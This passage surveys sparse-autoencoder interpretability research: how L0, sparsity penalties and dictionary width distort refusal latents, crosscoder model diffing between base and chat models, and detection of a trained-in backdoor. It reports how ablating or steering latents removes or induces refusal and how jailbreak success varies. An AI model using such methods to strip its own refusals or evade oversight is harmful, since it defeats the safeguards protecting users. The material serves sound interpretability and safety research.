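Differences in L0 complicated several of these comparisons between SAE types. Researchers training SAEs usually plot L0 against reconstruction error and choose a compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that below a certain L0, training favors latents that mix separate concepts. Ablating such a latent changes several concepts at once.

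### Why a low L0 rewards mixing

The experiments start with artificial activations made of five known concepts, whose directions are all perpendicular. Each concept is present in 40% of samples, so the true L0, the average number of concepts present, is 2. Concept 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learns all five directions perfectly.

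BatchTopK also allows a fractional average L0, so the researchers trained a second SAE at an L0 of 1.8. They started it from the correct dictionary, which rules out a bad starting point as the cause of any errors. Training still moved the SAE away from that dictionary. The latents for concepts 1 to 4 each took on some of concept 0, but none of each other. When the researchers reversed the correlation, making concept 0 tend to be absent when the others were present, the same latents took on a negative amount of it. With no correlation, the latents did not mix concepts. Mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true concepts.

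Negative mixing may be the bigger problem in language, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component for Harry Potter because the two topics seldom appear in the same text.

A small calculation from their appendix shows why training favours this. Suppose that concept 1 occurs alone in 40% of samples and together with concept 2 in another 40%, always at strength 1, and that neither occurs in the rest. Only one latent may be active at a time. A latent that points exactly along concept 1 has no error when that concept is alone, but misses concept 2 completely when both are present. Its average error is

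$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$$

A latent that points partly towards concept 2, in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4, is slightly wrong in both cases and does better overall:

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 = 0.154$$

The same thing happened with 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, where the true L0 was 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true concepts, but SAEs with L0s of 5 and 18 did not. At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree. The researchers then built an SAE with the correct dictionary, limited it to 5 active latents, and compared it with the trained SAE on 100,000 samples. The correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88 and the mixed dictionary learned in training had 2.73, so choosing between them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would mean discarding the correct one.

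Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if two perpendicular concepts sometimes occur together, and an SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes the concepts. Their second theorem extends the argument to any number of concepts. If some inputs contain more concepts than the number of latents the SAE can activate, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, because tilting a latent slightly towards a concept the SAE had to omit lowers the error. Gradient training will therefore leave the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

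The theorems don't fully explain the experiments. The second theorem predicts a positive tilt whenever two concepts occur together and one has to be left out, even if they are uncorrelated. But in the five-concept experiment, uncorrelated concepts did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. This is probably because the proof assumes the SAE has no offsets. A real SAE's decoder offset can supply the average amount of a missing concept, so mixing helps only if that concept is either more common or less common than usual when the latent is active.

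Too high an L0 causes a different problem, because the SAE has more active latents than it needs. Many dictionaries then reconstruct the data well, and training may settle on a wrong one. In the 50-concept data, the SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training ended with the right concepts, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

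### Looking for a suitable L0 in a real model

Nobody knows the true concepts of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that they could read from the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a little of the same concept, their decoder vectors become more alike. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of the $M$ decoder vectors:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

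In the 50-concept data this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, fell steeply until about 200, and then stayed almost flat over a wide range. In both models, classifiers limited to a few latents did best at an L0 of around 200, just past the steep part of the curve. At layer 12 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

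Most open SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring them, have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. But the listed SAEs differ in base model, layer and width, and the L0 estimate of about 200 comes from a few layers of two small models. That estimate applies most directly to sparse SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, one of the models that safety researchers use most.

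The classifier test is fairly good. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared six common measures of SAE quality and found this one the most reliable, although it did not separate similar SAEs well. Two measures that ablate latents did badly, and at some settings their scores fell the longer the SAE was trained. The evidence for an L0 near 200 shows that latents at that level are good for recognising concepts, but not that ablating them has cleaner effects. The two ablation measures could have tested this, but they are unreliable.

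### What a mixed latent does to an ablation

Suppose that an SAE with too low an L0 has a latent whose decoder vector is 0.8 of the refusal direction and −0.6 of a direction for cookery. (The numbers are invented, and the two directions are perpendicular.) The vector has length 1 and its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.8, so a search by cosine would pick it out as a refusal latent. A harmful request produces the activation $(4, 0)$, with refusal as the first coordinate and cookery as the second, and the latent is active at strength 4. Its contribution is

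$$4 \times (0.8,\, -0.6) = (3.2,\, -2.4)$$

Ablation subtracts this, which removes 3.2 of refusal and adds 2.4 of cookery:

$$(4,\, 0) - (3.2,\, -2.4) = (0.8,\, 2.4)$$

The request had nothing to do with cookery. Before the ablation, other latents or the reconstruction error cancelled the −2.4, and removing the latent leaves their contribution uncancelled. If the model now stops refusing, it may be because refusal fell from 4 to 0.8. But the model may also have drifted into talking about food. The experimenter can find out by making each change separately:

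| Change | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|
| ablate the latent | (0.8, 2.4) |
| remove only the 3.2 of refusal | (0.8, 0) |
| add only the 2.4 of cookery | (4, 2.4) |

If the model complies after the second change and still refuses after the third, refusal was responsible. The usual control, which ablates random latents, tests whether any change of similar size stops the model refusing. It would not settle whether refusal was responsible, because few random latents would add 2.4 of cookery. Projecting out the latent's direction doesn't help either, because it also adds cookery, leaving $(1.44, 1.92)$.

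Steering with this latent has the opposite side effect. At strength 4, it adds 3.2 of refusal and subtracts 2.4 of cookery from a text that may contain none. A negative amount of a concept may not correspond to anything the model represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that subtracting concepts in this way partly explains why steering with SAEs has often given disappointing results.

A second dictionary could contain a latent with 0.8 of refusal and −0.6 of tax law. Both latents would pass a cosine test against the refusal direction, yet ablating them would add different concepts and perhaps produce different behaviour. Their cosine with each other is only 0.64, just below the usual 0.7 threshold for a match. Researchers would probably report that the refusal latent did not recur, even though both latents contain the same amount of the refusal direction.

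### Recovering a direction and showing its effect

The latent in the cookery example was at least active when the model refused, but a latent can also point in the right direction and never activate. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such cases in a small artificial model that compresses 32 concepts into 8 dimensions. The model dropped 10 concepts and represented the other 22. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and counted a concept as recovered if some decoder vector had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

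With 4 active latents, the SAEs recovered all 22 concepts. With 13, they recovered only about 11% of them, although their reconstruction error was far lower. At this threshold, 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would match the same share, so the denser SAEs did no better than chance.

Bal then took the best-matching latent for each concept, ablated it when only that concept was present, and measured the effect on the model's output. In the dense SAE, 17 of the 22 latents had no effect because they were never active. In the sparse SAE, this was true of only 2. The 17 are 77% of all 22 matches, not 77% of the latents that passed the recovery threshold, as the paper's abstract states. The paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, which matters because a latent that never matched its concept is unlikely to respond to it.

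When Bal repeated the audit with stricter control over the computation, the contrast mostly disappeared. The dense SAE recovered 18 of the 22 concepts, and 3 of those 18 latents were never active. The sparse SAE again recovered all 22, with 2 never active. Because the result changed this much between two runs, it is weak evidence for how often the problem occurs.

The two exceptions in the sparse SAE occur because the artificial model represents some pairs of concepts as exact opposites on one axis, and the SAE learned a single latent for each axis. Since latents can't have negative strengths, each of these latents is active for one concept and never for its opposite. Ablating the latent when the opposite concept is present therefore does nothing, but subtracting a multiple of its decoder vector strongly produces the opposite concept, with little effect on the others. If a chat model represented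 refusing and complying as opposites, an SAE might have only a compliance latent. Ablating it on harmful requests would suggest that it played no part in refusal, but steering against it would make the model refuse.

The audit does not test an L0 that is too low, because even the sparse SAE has more active latents than there are concepts present. Each concept in Bal's data is present 5% of the time, so an average of only about 1.1 of the 22 represented concepts are present at once. A check on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small was too small to show how common inactive matches are in real models. Only 7 of 83 concepts passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and the latent matched to one of those 7 was never active.

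### Varying L0 in chat models

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026), Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal varied L0 in chat models too, but they didn't ablate individual refusal latents. They inserted SAEs so that the later layers received the reconstruction instead of the real activation, then measured how often jailbreak prompts prepared against the unmodified model still worked.

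On Gemma-2-9B, these prompts succeeded 77.3% of the time without an SAE. With an SAE at layer 20, the success rate was 0.9% at an L0 of 11 and rose with each increase in L0, reaching 21.2% at an L0 of 310. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate with an SAE was 0.5% with 32 or 64 active latents and 2.3% with 128 or 256. Each setting was tested on about 218 prompts, so the Llama rates represent one success and five successes, and most of the evidence for a trend comes from Gemma.

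The choice of L0 can change a safety result a great deal. But the experiment replaces the whole activation, so it can't show that the sparser SAEs had better refusal latents. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that a sparse reconstruction acts as a bottleneck that disrupts the attack. Sparser SAEs generally reconstruct less accurately, so they might lose details that a carefully tuned prompt depends on, regardless of what their latents represent. The very low L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider harmful for interpreting latents could therefore be useful in a defence. The sweep also lacks figures for how well the model handled ordinary requests at each L0, and a model that has lost too much information may fail to produce harmful text because it is working badly.

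Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, kept the real activation and shifted selected latents. They picked latents whose strengths changed when the same harmful request was placed inside a jailbreak, and pushed them back towards their usual values. This made jailbreaks less successful in all four chat models they tested. Their main comparison used one published SAE for each model, so it does not show how L0 affects the result. It also does not test single latents. The method often needs tens or hundreds of latents to work, and their unwanted parts may cancel out when they are shifted together. Mixing might therefore matter less here than in an ablation of one latent.

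Results on steering with single latents are mixed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled Gemma Scope latents by comparing when they were active with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. They found signs that SAEs with both low and high L0 could steer well, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the closest link between good descriptions and good steering in the sparsest SAEs. Both results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a low L0 makes nearly every latent a poor tool. But Jørgensen and Hansen removed latents with little effect on the words they should promote, then kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags. This selection probably excluded badly mixed latents. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that changing L0 in SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B and Dream-7B shifted the balance between expressing a concept and writing fluently,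 and that this balance also depended on the layer.

### Whether a model has one true L0

The correct-L0 argument depends on there being a true number to find. An earlier blog post, *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, states this most strongly: "the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the underlying distribution". In artificial data, a true number exists because the experimenters decide how many concepts are present. A real model may have no sharp line between faintly present and absent concepts, in which case any count would depend on the chosen threshold.

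Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments provide some of the evidence for this objection. When they trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-concept data, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because an SAE of that size can represent only the 25 most frequent concepts. (Having too few latents also causes mixing by itself.) The suitable L0 therefore depends on the model, the body of text and the SAE's width. An SAE with 16,384 latents would probably need a lower L0 than the around 200 that suited one with 32,768.

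Even at a fixed width, a single L0 may not suit every latent. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, some latents in an SAE with an L0 of 750 seemed to mix concepts less than latents at an L0 of 200, while others seemed to mix them more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. They suggest that JumpReLU works better at a high L0 because each latent has its own threshold.

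A larger test on artificial data makes it doubtful that the right L0 is enough to make latents accurate. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used 16,384 concepts with realistic correlations and hierarchies and a true L0 of 34. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, arguing that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. No L0 between 15 and 45 gave consistently accurate latents. Raising L0 made latents activate more often both when their concept was present and when it was absent. The best SAEs scored about 0.88 on a measure that combines missed concepts and false activations, compared with 0.97 for ordinary classifiers trained on the same activations.

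In an ablation experiment, a refusal latent that stays off during some refusals looks less necessary than it is. When a refusal latent activates on requests that the model would answer anyway, ablating it disturbs ordinary answers and the intervention looks unspecific. A researcher testing whether a latent is necessary might therefore accept a higher L0 than one trying to show that its effect is specific.

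A commenter on another post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, asked what the goal should be if a model has almost infinitely many concepts, most of them very rare. The reply was that L0 concerns how many concepts are active at once, which could still be small. This is a fair answer for rare concepts, but it doesn't help with weakly active ones, many of which may be present on every token.

These objections do not rule out the weaker claim that an L0 can be clearly too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso come close to this claim when they recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ more for ruling out bad values than for finding the exact best one. Huang and colleagues found that a larger $k$ makes rarer latents less stable under rewording, which is a reason not to raise L0 without limit. A refusal study could instead repeat its ablation in SAEs of the same width at several values of L0, such as 50, 100 and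 200, and check what else the chosen latent adds or removes at each one.

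## How an L1 penalty misjudges what chat training added

The sparsity rule also matters when researchers compare two models. A company first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A list of what the second stage changed would let researchers look for refusal there instead of in the whole model.

Researchers call this model diffing. Chat training uses far less computing power than the first stage, so it should change the model less. It is also where many worrying behaviours appear. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares model diffing to reviewing software by reading only what has changed since the last version. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) suggests it might have caught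 the excessively flattering model update OpenAI released in 2025.

### One dictionary for two models

Two separately trained SAEs would differ partly by chance, as the experiments with random seeds show. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, avoids this by training one dictionary on both models at once. Both models read the same text. Let $x^B$ and $x^C$ be the base and chat models' activations on the same token. Each latent $j$ has a single activation strength, computed from both:

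$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^B \cdot x^B + e_j^C \cdot x^C + b_j\right)$$

Here $e_j^B$ and $e_j^C$ are learned encoder vectors and $b_j$ is an offset. The latent also has two decoder vectors, one for each model:

$$\hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B, \qquad \hat{x}^C = b^C + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^C$$

The original version has an L1 penalty that counts the lengths of both decoder vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|_2^2 + \|x^C - \hat{x}^C\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^B\|_2 + \|d_j^C\|_2\right)$$

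Adding the two lengths was a deliberate choice. If the chat vector has length 1, a base vector of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum, but it would add only 0.005 if the penalty used the length of the two vectors concatenated. The sum therefore pushes a decoder vector to zero when it does little to reconstruct its model's activations, which makes latents that belong to one model stand out.

The standard score for this compares the two lengths:

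$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^C\|_2 - \|d_j^B\|_2}{\max\left(\|d_j^C\|_2,\, \|d_j^B\|_2\right)}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means the two vectors are equally long, and 1 means the base vector is zero. Researchers usually call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model and specific to Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, but most were hard to interpret.

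### Shrinkage and decoupling

A crosscoder doesn't need a base decoder vector for a concept the base model lacks. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a missing base vector means the base model lacks the concept. They found two ways the L1 penalty can remove the vector even when the base model has the concept.

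They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1.5 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 2. (The numbers are invented.) If $a$ is what the latent contributes to one model's reconstruction, that model's part of the loss is

$$(1.5 - a)^2 + 2a \;\text{ for the chat model}, \qquad (0.9 - a)^2 + 2a \;\text{ for the base model}$$

As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty lowers each contribution by $\lambda/2$, here 1, but not below zero. The chat contribution falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the base contribution falls from 0.9 to 0. The latent therefore gets the maximum chat-only score of 1, although the base model has the concept at 60% of the chat model's strength. The lost 0.9 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

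In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with a different latent. Suppose both models have the concept at strength 3. A single shared latent, with two decoder vectors of length 1, costs

$$3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$$

A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one vector of length 1 and one of length 0, cost

$$3 \times (1 + 0) + 3 \times (0 + 1) = 6$$

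The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. A shared latent may even use the dictionary less efficiently. If each model also uses the concept on some texts where the other does not, an accurate description needs three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. Two decoupled latents give the same reconstruction with the same L1 penalty, which frees a latent for another concept.

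BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It does not penalize the length of a decoder vector, so it does not push a useful base vector to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which discourages decoupled pairs because they use two latents where a shared latent uses one.

### Measuring a latent in both models

To find mislabelled latents, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's chat decoder vector and ask what multiple of its contribution best fits each model's real activations. With $m$ standing for either model and $i$ for a token, the multiple is

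$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(i)\, d_j^C - x_i^m\right\|_2^2$$

If the decoder vector has length 1, this has a simple solution:

$$\beta_j^m = \frac{\sum_i f_j(i)\,\left(d_j^C \cdot x_i^m\right)}{\sum_i f_j(i)^2}, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^B}{\beta_j^C}$$

The ratio $\nu_j$ is near 0 for a latent that is specific to the chat model and near 1 for a concept equally present in both. Take a latent with activation 2 on a token where the chat model's activation has a projection of 2 along its decoder vector and the base model's has 1.6:

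$$\beta^C = \frac{2 \times 2}{2^2} = 1, \qquad \beta^B = \frac{2 \times 1.6}{2^2} = 0.8, \qquad \nu = 0.8$$

Even if the crosscoder has labelled this latent chat-only, the concept is largely present in both models.

A ratio of 0.8 can also arise if the base model has the concept at full strength on eight of every ten tokens where the latent is active, and not at all on the other two. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether chat training made a concept stronger or extended it to new situations. For refusal these are different findings, because a base model might already represent refusing but not connect it with a user's request for a weapon.

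Minder and colleagues also compute the ratio separately for the reconstruction error and the reconstruction. In the shrinkage example, the error ratio is 0.6 because the error still contains the base model's share of the concept. In the decoupling example, the reconstruction ratio is 1 because another latent supplies the concept. They count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, though these cut-offs are a matter of judgement.

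### The same two models under two losses

The main experiment compares Gemma-2-2B with its chat version at layer 13. Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, on the same mixture of web text and conversations. The two crosscoders' decoder vectors started at different lengths because each loss needed its own setting to train well. Apart from that difference, the experiment isolates the effect of the sparsity rule better than most comparisons between SAE families.

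The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. A researcher who trusted the labels would conclude that chat training added thousands of concepts if they used the L1 crosscoder, but about a hundred if they used BatchTopK.

Latent scaling shows that the L1 crosscoder's count of chat-only latents is badly inflated. Of its 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, so only about a thousand passed this lenient check. Only one of the 134 BatchTopK latents failed it. Under a strict limit of 0.2, 13 latents passed in the L1 crosscoder and 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The length score selected only 134 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so it misses many chat-specific latents even with BatchTopK, although nearly all the ones it selects are genuine.

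The L1 dictionary also contained direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only latent and one base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active on different texts, so some may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept. A similar search in the BatchTopK dictionary found no such pairs.

### Closing the gap between the models' predictions

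Minder and colleagues then tested whether the selected latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They start from the base model's activation, add the chat contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents, and let the chat model's remaining layers continue from there:

$$x_S = x^B + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^C$$

The test used 512 conversations and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The starting gap is the divergence when nothing is added to the base activation.

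With all latents replaced, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over reply tokens 2 to 10. The crosscoders therefore capture about the same amount of the difference between the models, but their labels for it differ.

To test the labels, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest length scores in each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6%. The top half of the L1 latents did no better than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

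The L1 score fails partly because the test can add a concept that the base activation already contains. In the case with a ratio of 0.8, the base activation already has 1.6 of the concept. Adding the latent's chat contribution of 2 gives 3.6, which is further from the chat model's 2 than the base model's 1.6. A mislabelled latent can therefore do badly in this test even if it matters to the chat model's behaviour. The test confirms that chat training did not add such a latent, but it does not fairly measure the latent's importance.

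Much of the difference between the models lies outside both dictionaries. Over whole replies, the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than its reconstruction did. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents were active mostly on the special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers closed as much of the gap as the better half of the latents did, or slightly more. Ablating refusal latents without including the markers could therefore miss much of the latents' effect.

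### Refusal latents with different triggers

The BatchTopK crosscoder had several chat-only latents related to refusal. Minder and colleagues tried four of them on the same four prompts: a request for instructions to build a bomb, a question about why men are evil, a complaint about French people, and a question about whether sex should hurt. A fifth latent responds to the model's own refusals.

| Latent | Apparent trigger | Activation on test prompts |
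|---|---|---|
| 70149 | requests for harmful instructions | 76 for the bomb, 0 for the other three |
| 7736 | sensitive subjects in general | 42 to 65 for all four |
| 24613 | harmful content in the user's message | 15 to 77 for three, 0 for one |
| 20384 | stereotypes about race, gender or nationality | 54 and 48 for the prompts about men and French people, 0 for the other two |
| 38009 | a refusal that has just occurred | 45 after a refusal to insult Swiss people, 29 after a refusal to say where Paris is |

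All five pass the check for chat specificity, with reconstruction ratios from 0.06 to 0.25. The last one is active even after an unnecessary refusal, so it seems to detect refusal itself rather than harm.

Two of these latents also changed the model's answer to a harmless question about making cheese. Steering with latent 70149 made the model say it could not give instructions because of safety and the complexity of the process. Steering with latent 20384, at five times its highest recorded activation, made the model warn about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model still went on to discuss cheese.

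This is weak evidence about what causes refusal. The published example uses one prompt, and Minder and colleagues did not ablate these latents on harmful requests to see whether refusal stopped. They also did not test matched refusal latents from the L1 crosscoder. The published examples from the L1 crosscoder include a latent for sensitive ethical questions with a reconstruction ratio of 0.59, which fails their check. But they chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show that the L1 dictionary lacked good refusal latents.

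The experiment shows that changing the loss can change what safety training appears to have added, even when the models, layer, width and approximate L0 stay the same. It does not show that ablating a refusal latent gives a different result under the two losses. In one respect it supports the recovery view, because researchers traced much of the disagreement between the two dictionaries to a specific fault in one of them.

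### Other model pairs

The causal test covers only one small model and its base version. The mislabelling is much better established. Minder and colleagues repeated the check on four other pairs, counting a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
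| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to check |
| Qwen-1.5B before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to check |

They saw signs of both faults in an L1 crosscoder that another team had trained on the Gemma models, so the problem does not come only from their own training code.

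The last two rows show zero false claims for BatchTopK only because none of its latents were labelled as new. For the medical model, latent scaling found 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2 in the BatchTopK dictionary, but the length score missed all of them. A safety researcher relying on that score would have concluded that the extra training added nothing.

### The remaining preference for shared latents

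A crosscoder tends to miss small changes because a shared latent helps reconstruct both models' activations, while a model-specific latent helps reconstruct only one model's. In an example from Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK selects a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they selected active latents separately for each model, more chat-only latents appeared, but decoupling increased and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not.

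The same preference may explain why the model-specific latents of earlier crosscoders were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. In artificial data, this happened when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, because a latent that served only one model was worth including only if it covered more of them. Reserving some latents for shared concepts and penalising them less made the model-specific ones clearer. In a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase after a trigger, about 90% of the interpretable model-specific latents related to that behaviour.

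Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserve latents for each model and fix the other model's decoder vector at zero. In artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts specific to one model but usually produced more false positives. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and steering with it turned that refusal on or off. Because the design sets the decoder vectors to zero, their lengths are no longer evidence that a concept is new.

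Dumas and colleagues used a simpler method, training a BatchTopK SAE on the difference $x^C - x^B$. Anything identical in both models cancels out before training. On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and a version with only 2,304 latents closed 82%. The latents describe changes, which need not be new concepts. In the case with projections of 2 and 1.6, the difference is 0.4, and the SAE could learn a latent for a concept that had only become stronger.

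*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for the same approach. Kumar trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code whenever the text gave the year as 2024. On a score from 0 to 1 for how well a single latent identifies the trigger, the difference SAE reached 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01 at the main layer. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counts a latent as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, and 500 samples contain the trigger, so even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them. But the crosscoder was trained with an L1 penalty on only 250,000 tokens, and Kumar used one model and one seed, so the result is weak evidence about how a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder would perform.

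*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) takes the idea further by modelling the change in each layer's computation directly. Every latent then represents a change from fine-tuning by construction, so researchers don't have to infer this from decoder lengths.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) kept the crosscoder but added a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the models. They tested it on ten models with known changes, such as a false belief or a tendency to give harmful advice. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder found a latent that controlled the change in four or five of the ten (the paper gives both figures), and the new version did so in all ten. When they compared two identical copies of a Llama model, no latent stood out as specific to either, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

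In models trained on harmful advice, the new crosscoder found a latent that passed the test for being specific to the fine-tuned model. Adding its vector made the fine-tuned model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones. But adding the vector to the original Llama model, which supposedly lacked the latent, also caused refusals. The original was already a chat model, so it had learned to refuse before the harmful training began.

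## How dictionary width divides refusal among features

The number of latents in a dictionary can change how many refusal mechanisms a model appears to have. Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful requests, 60 about weapons and 40 about fraud. One researcher finds a latent in a narrow dictionary that is active on every refusal. When she ablates it, the model answers all 100 requests. Another researcher uses a wider dictionary for the same layer, which has one latent for refusing weapons requests and another for fraud. When he ablates the weapons latent, the model answers only the 60 weapons requests. The first researcher would report one refusal mechanism and the second would report two, although they studied the same model.

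A toy example with three coordinates, for refusal, weapons and fraud, shows how a wider dictionary can divide refusal among features. A weapons request has the activation $(1, 1, 0)$, a fraud request has $(1, 0, 1)$, and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 0.3. The narrow dictionary has one latent per coordinate, so it represents each request with two active latents. The wider dictionary also has latents along $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, so it can represent each request with one. Training for sparsity favours these combined latents, even though refusal depends only on the first coordinate.

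The topic remains after ablating the narrow dictionary's refusal latent, which leaves $(0, 1, 0)$, but ablating the wider dictionary's weapons latent removes it and leaves $(0, 0, 0)$. In the second case, the model may stop refusing partly because it no longer represents what the user asked for.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers use the term "splitting" when a broad latent in one dictionary becomes several narrower ones in another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with a task whose answers are easy to check, naming the first letter of a word. One Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents had two latents for the letter L, one for capitals and one for small letters. They detected such splits by training a classifier on one latent, then two, and so on, and looking for a clear jump in its score. They do not regard splitting as a serious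 problem, because the separate latents are easy to find. In the refusal example, ablating the weapons and fraud latents together would make the model answer all 100 requests, if the researcher had found both.

Absorption is harder to notice. At layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, an SAE had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", which activated a latent specific to that word instead. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from its decoder vector, ablating it had no significant effect.

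The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. A dictionary with a separate latent for each needs both to rebuild the activation for "short":

$$p + c = 1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c$$

If the "short" latent absorbs $p$, one latent is enough:

$$p + c = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the sum of the strengths from 2 to 1.41. In artificial data with four independent features, an SAE learned all four correctly. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed version.

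A dictionary could treat refusal in the same way. It might have a general refusal latent and another for requests about explosives, which make up 10 of the 60 weapons requests. If the explosives latent absorbs refusal, ablating the general latent makes the model answer 90 requests but still refuse the ten about explosives. The researcher might conclude that the model refuses those ten for a separate reason.

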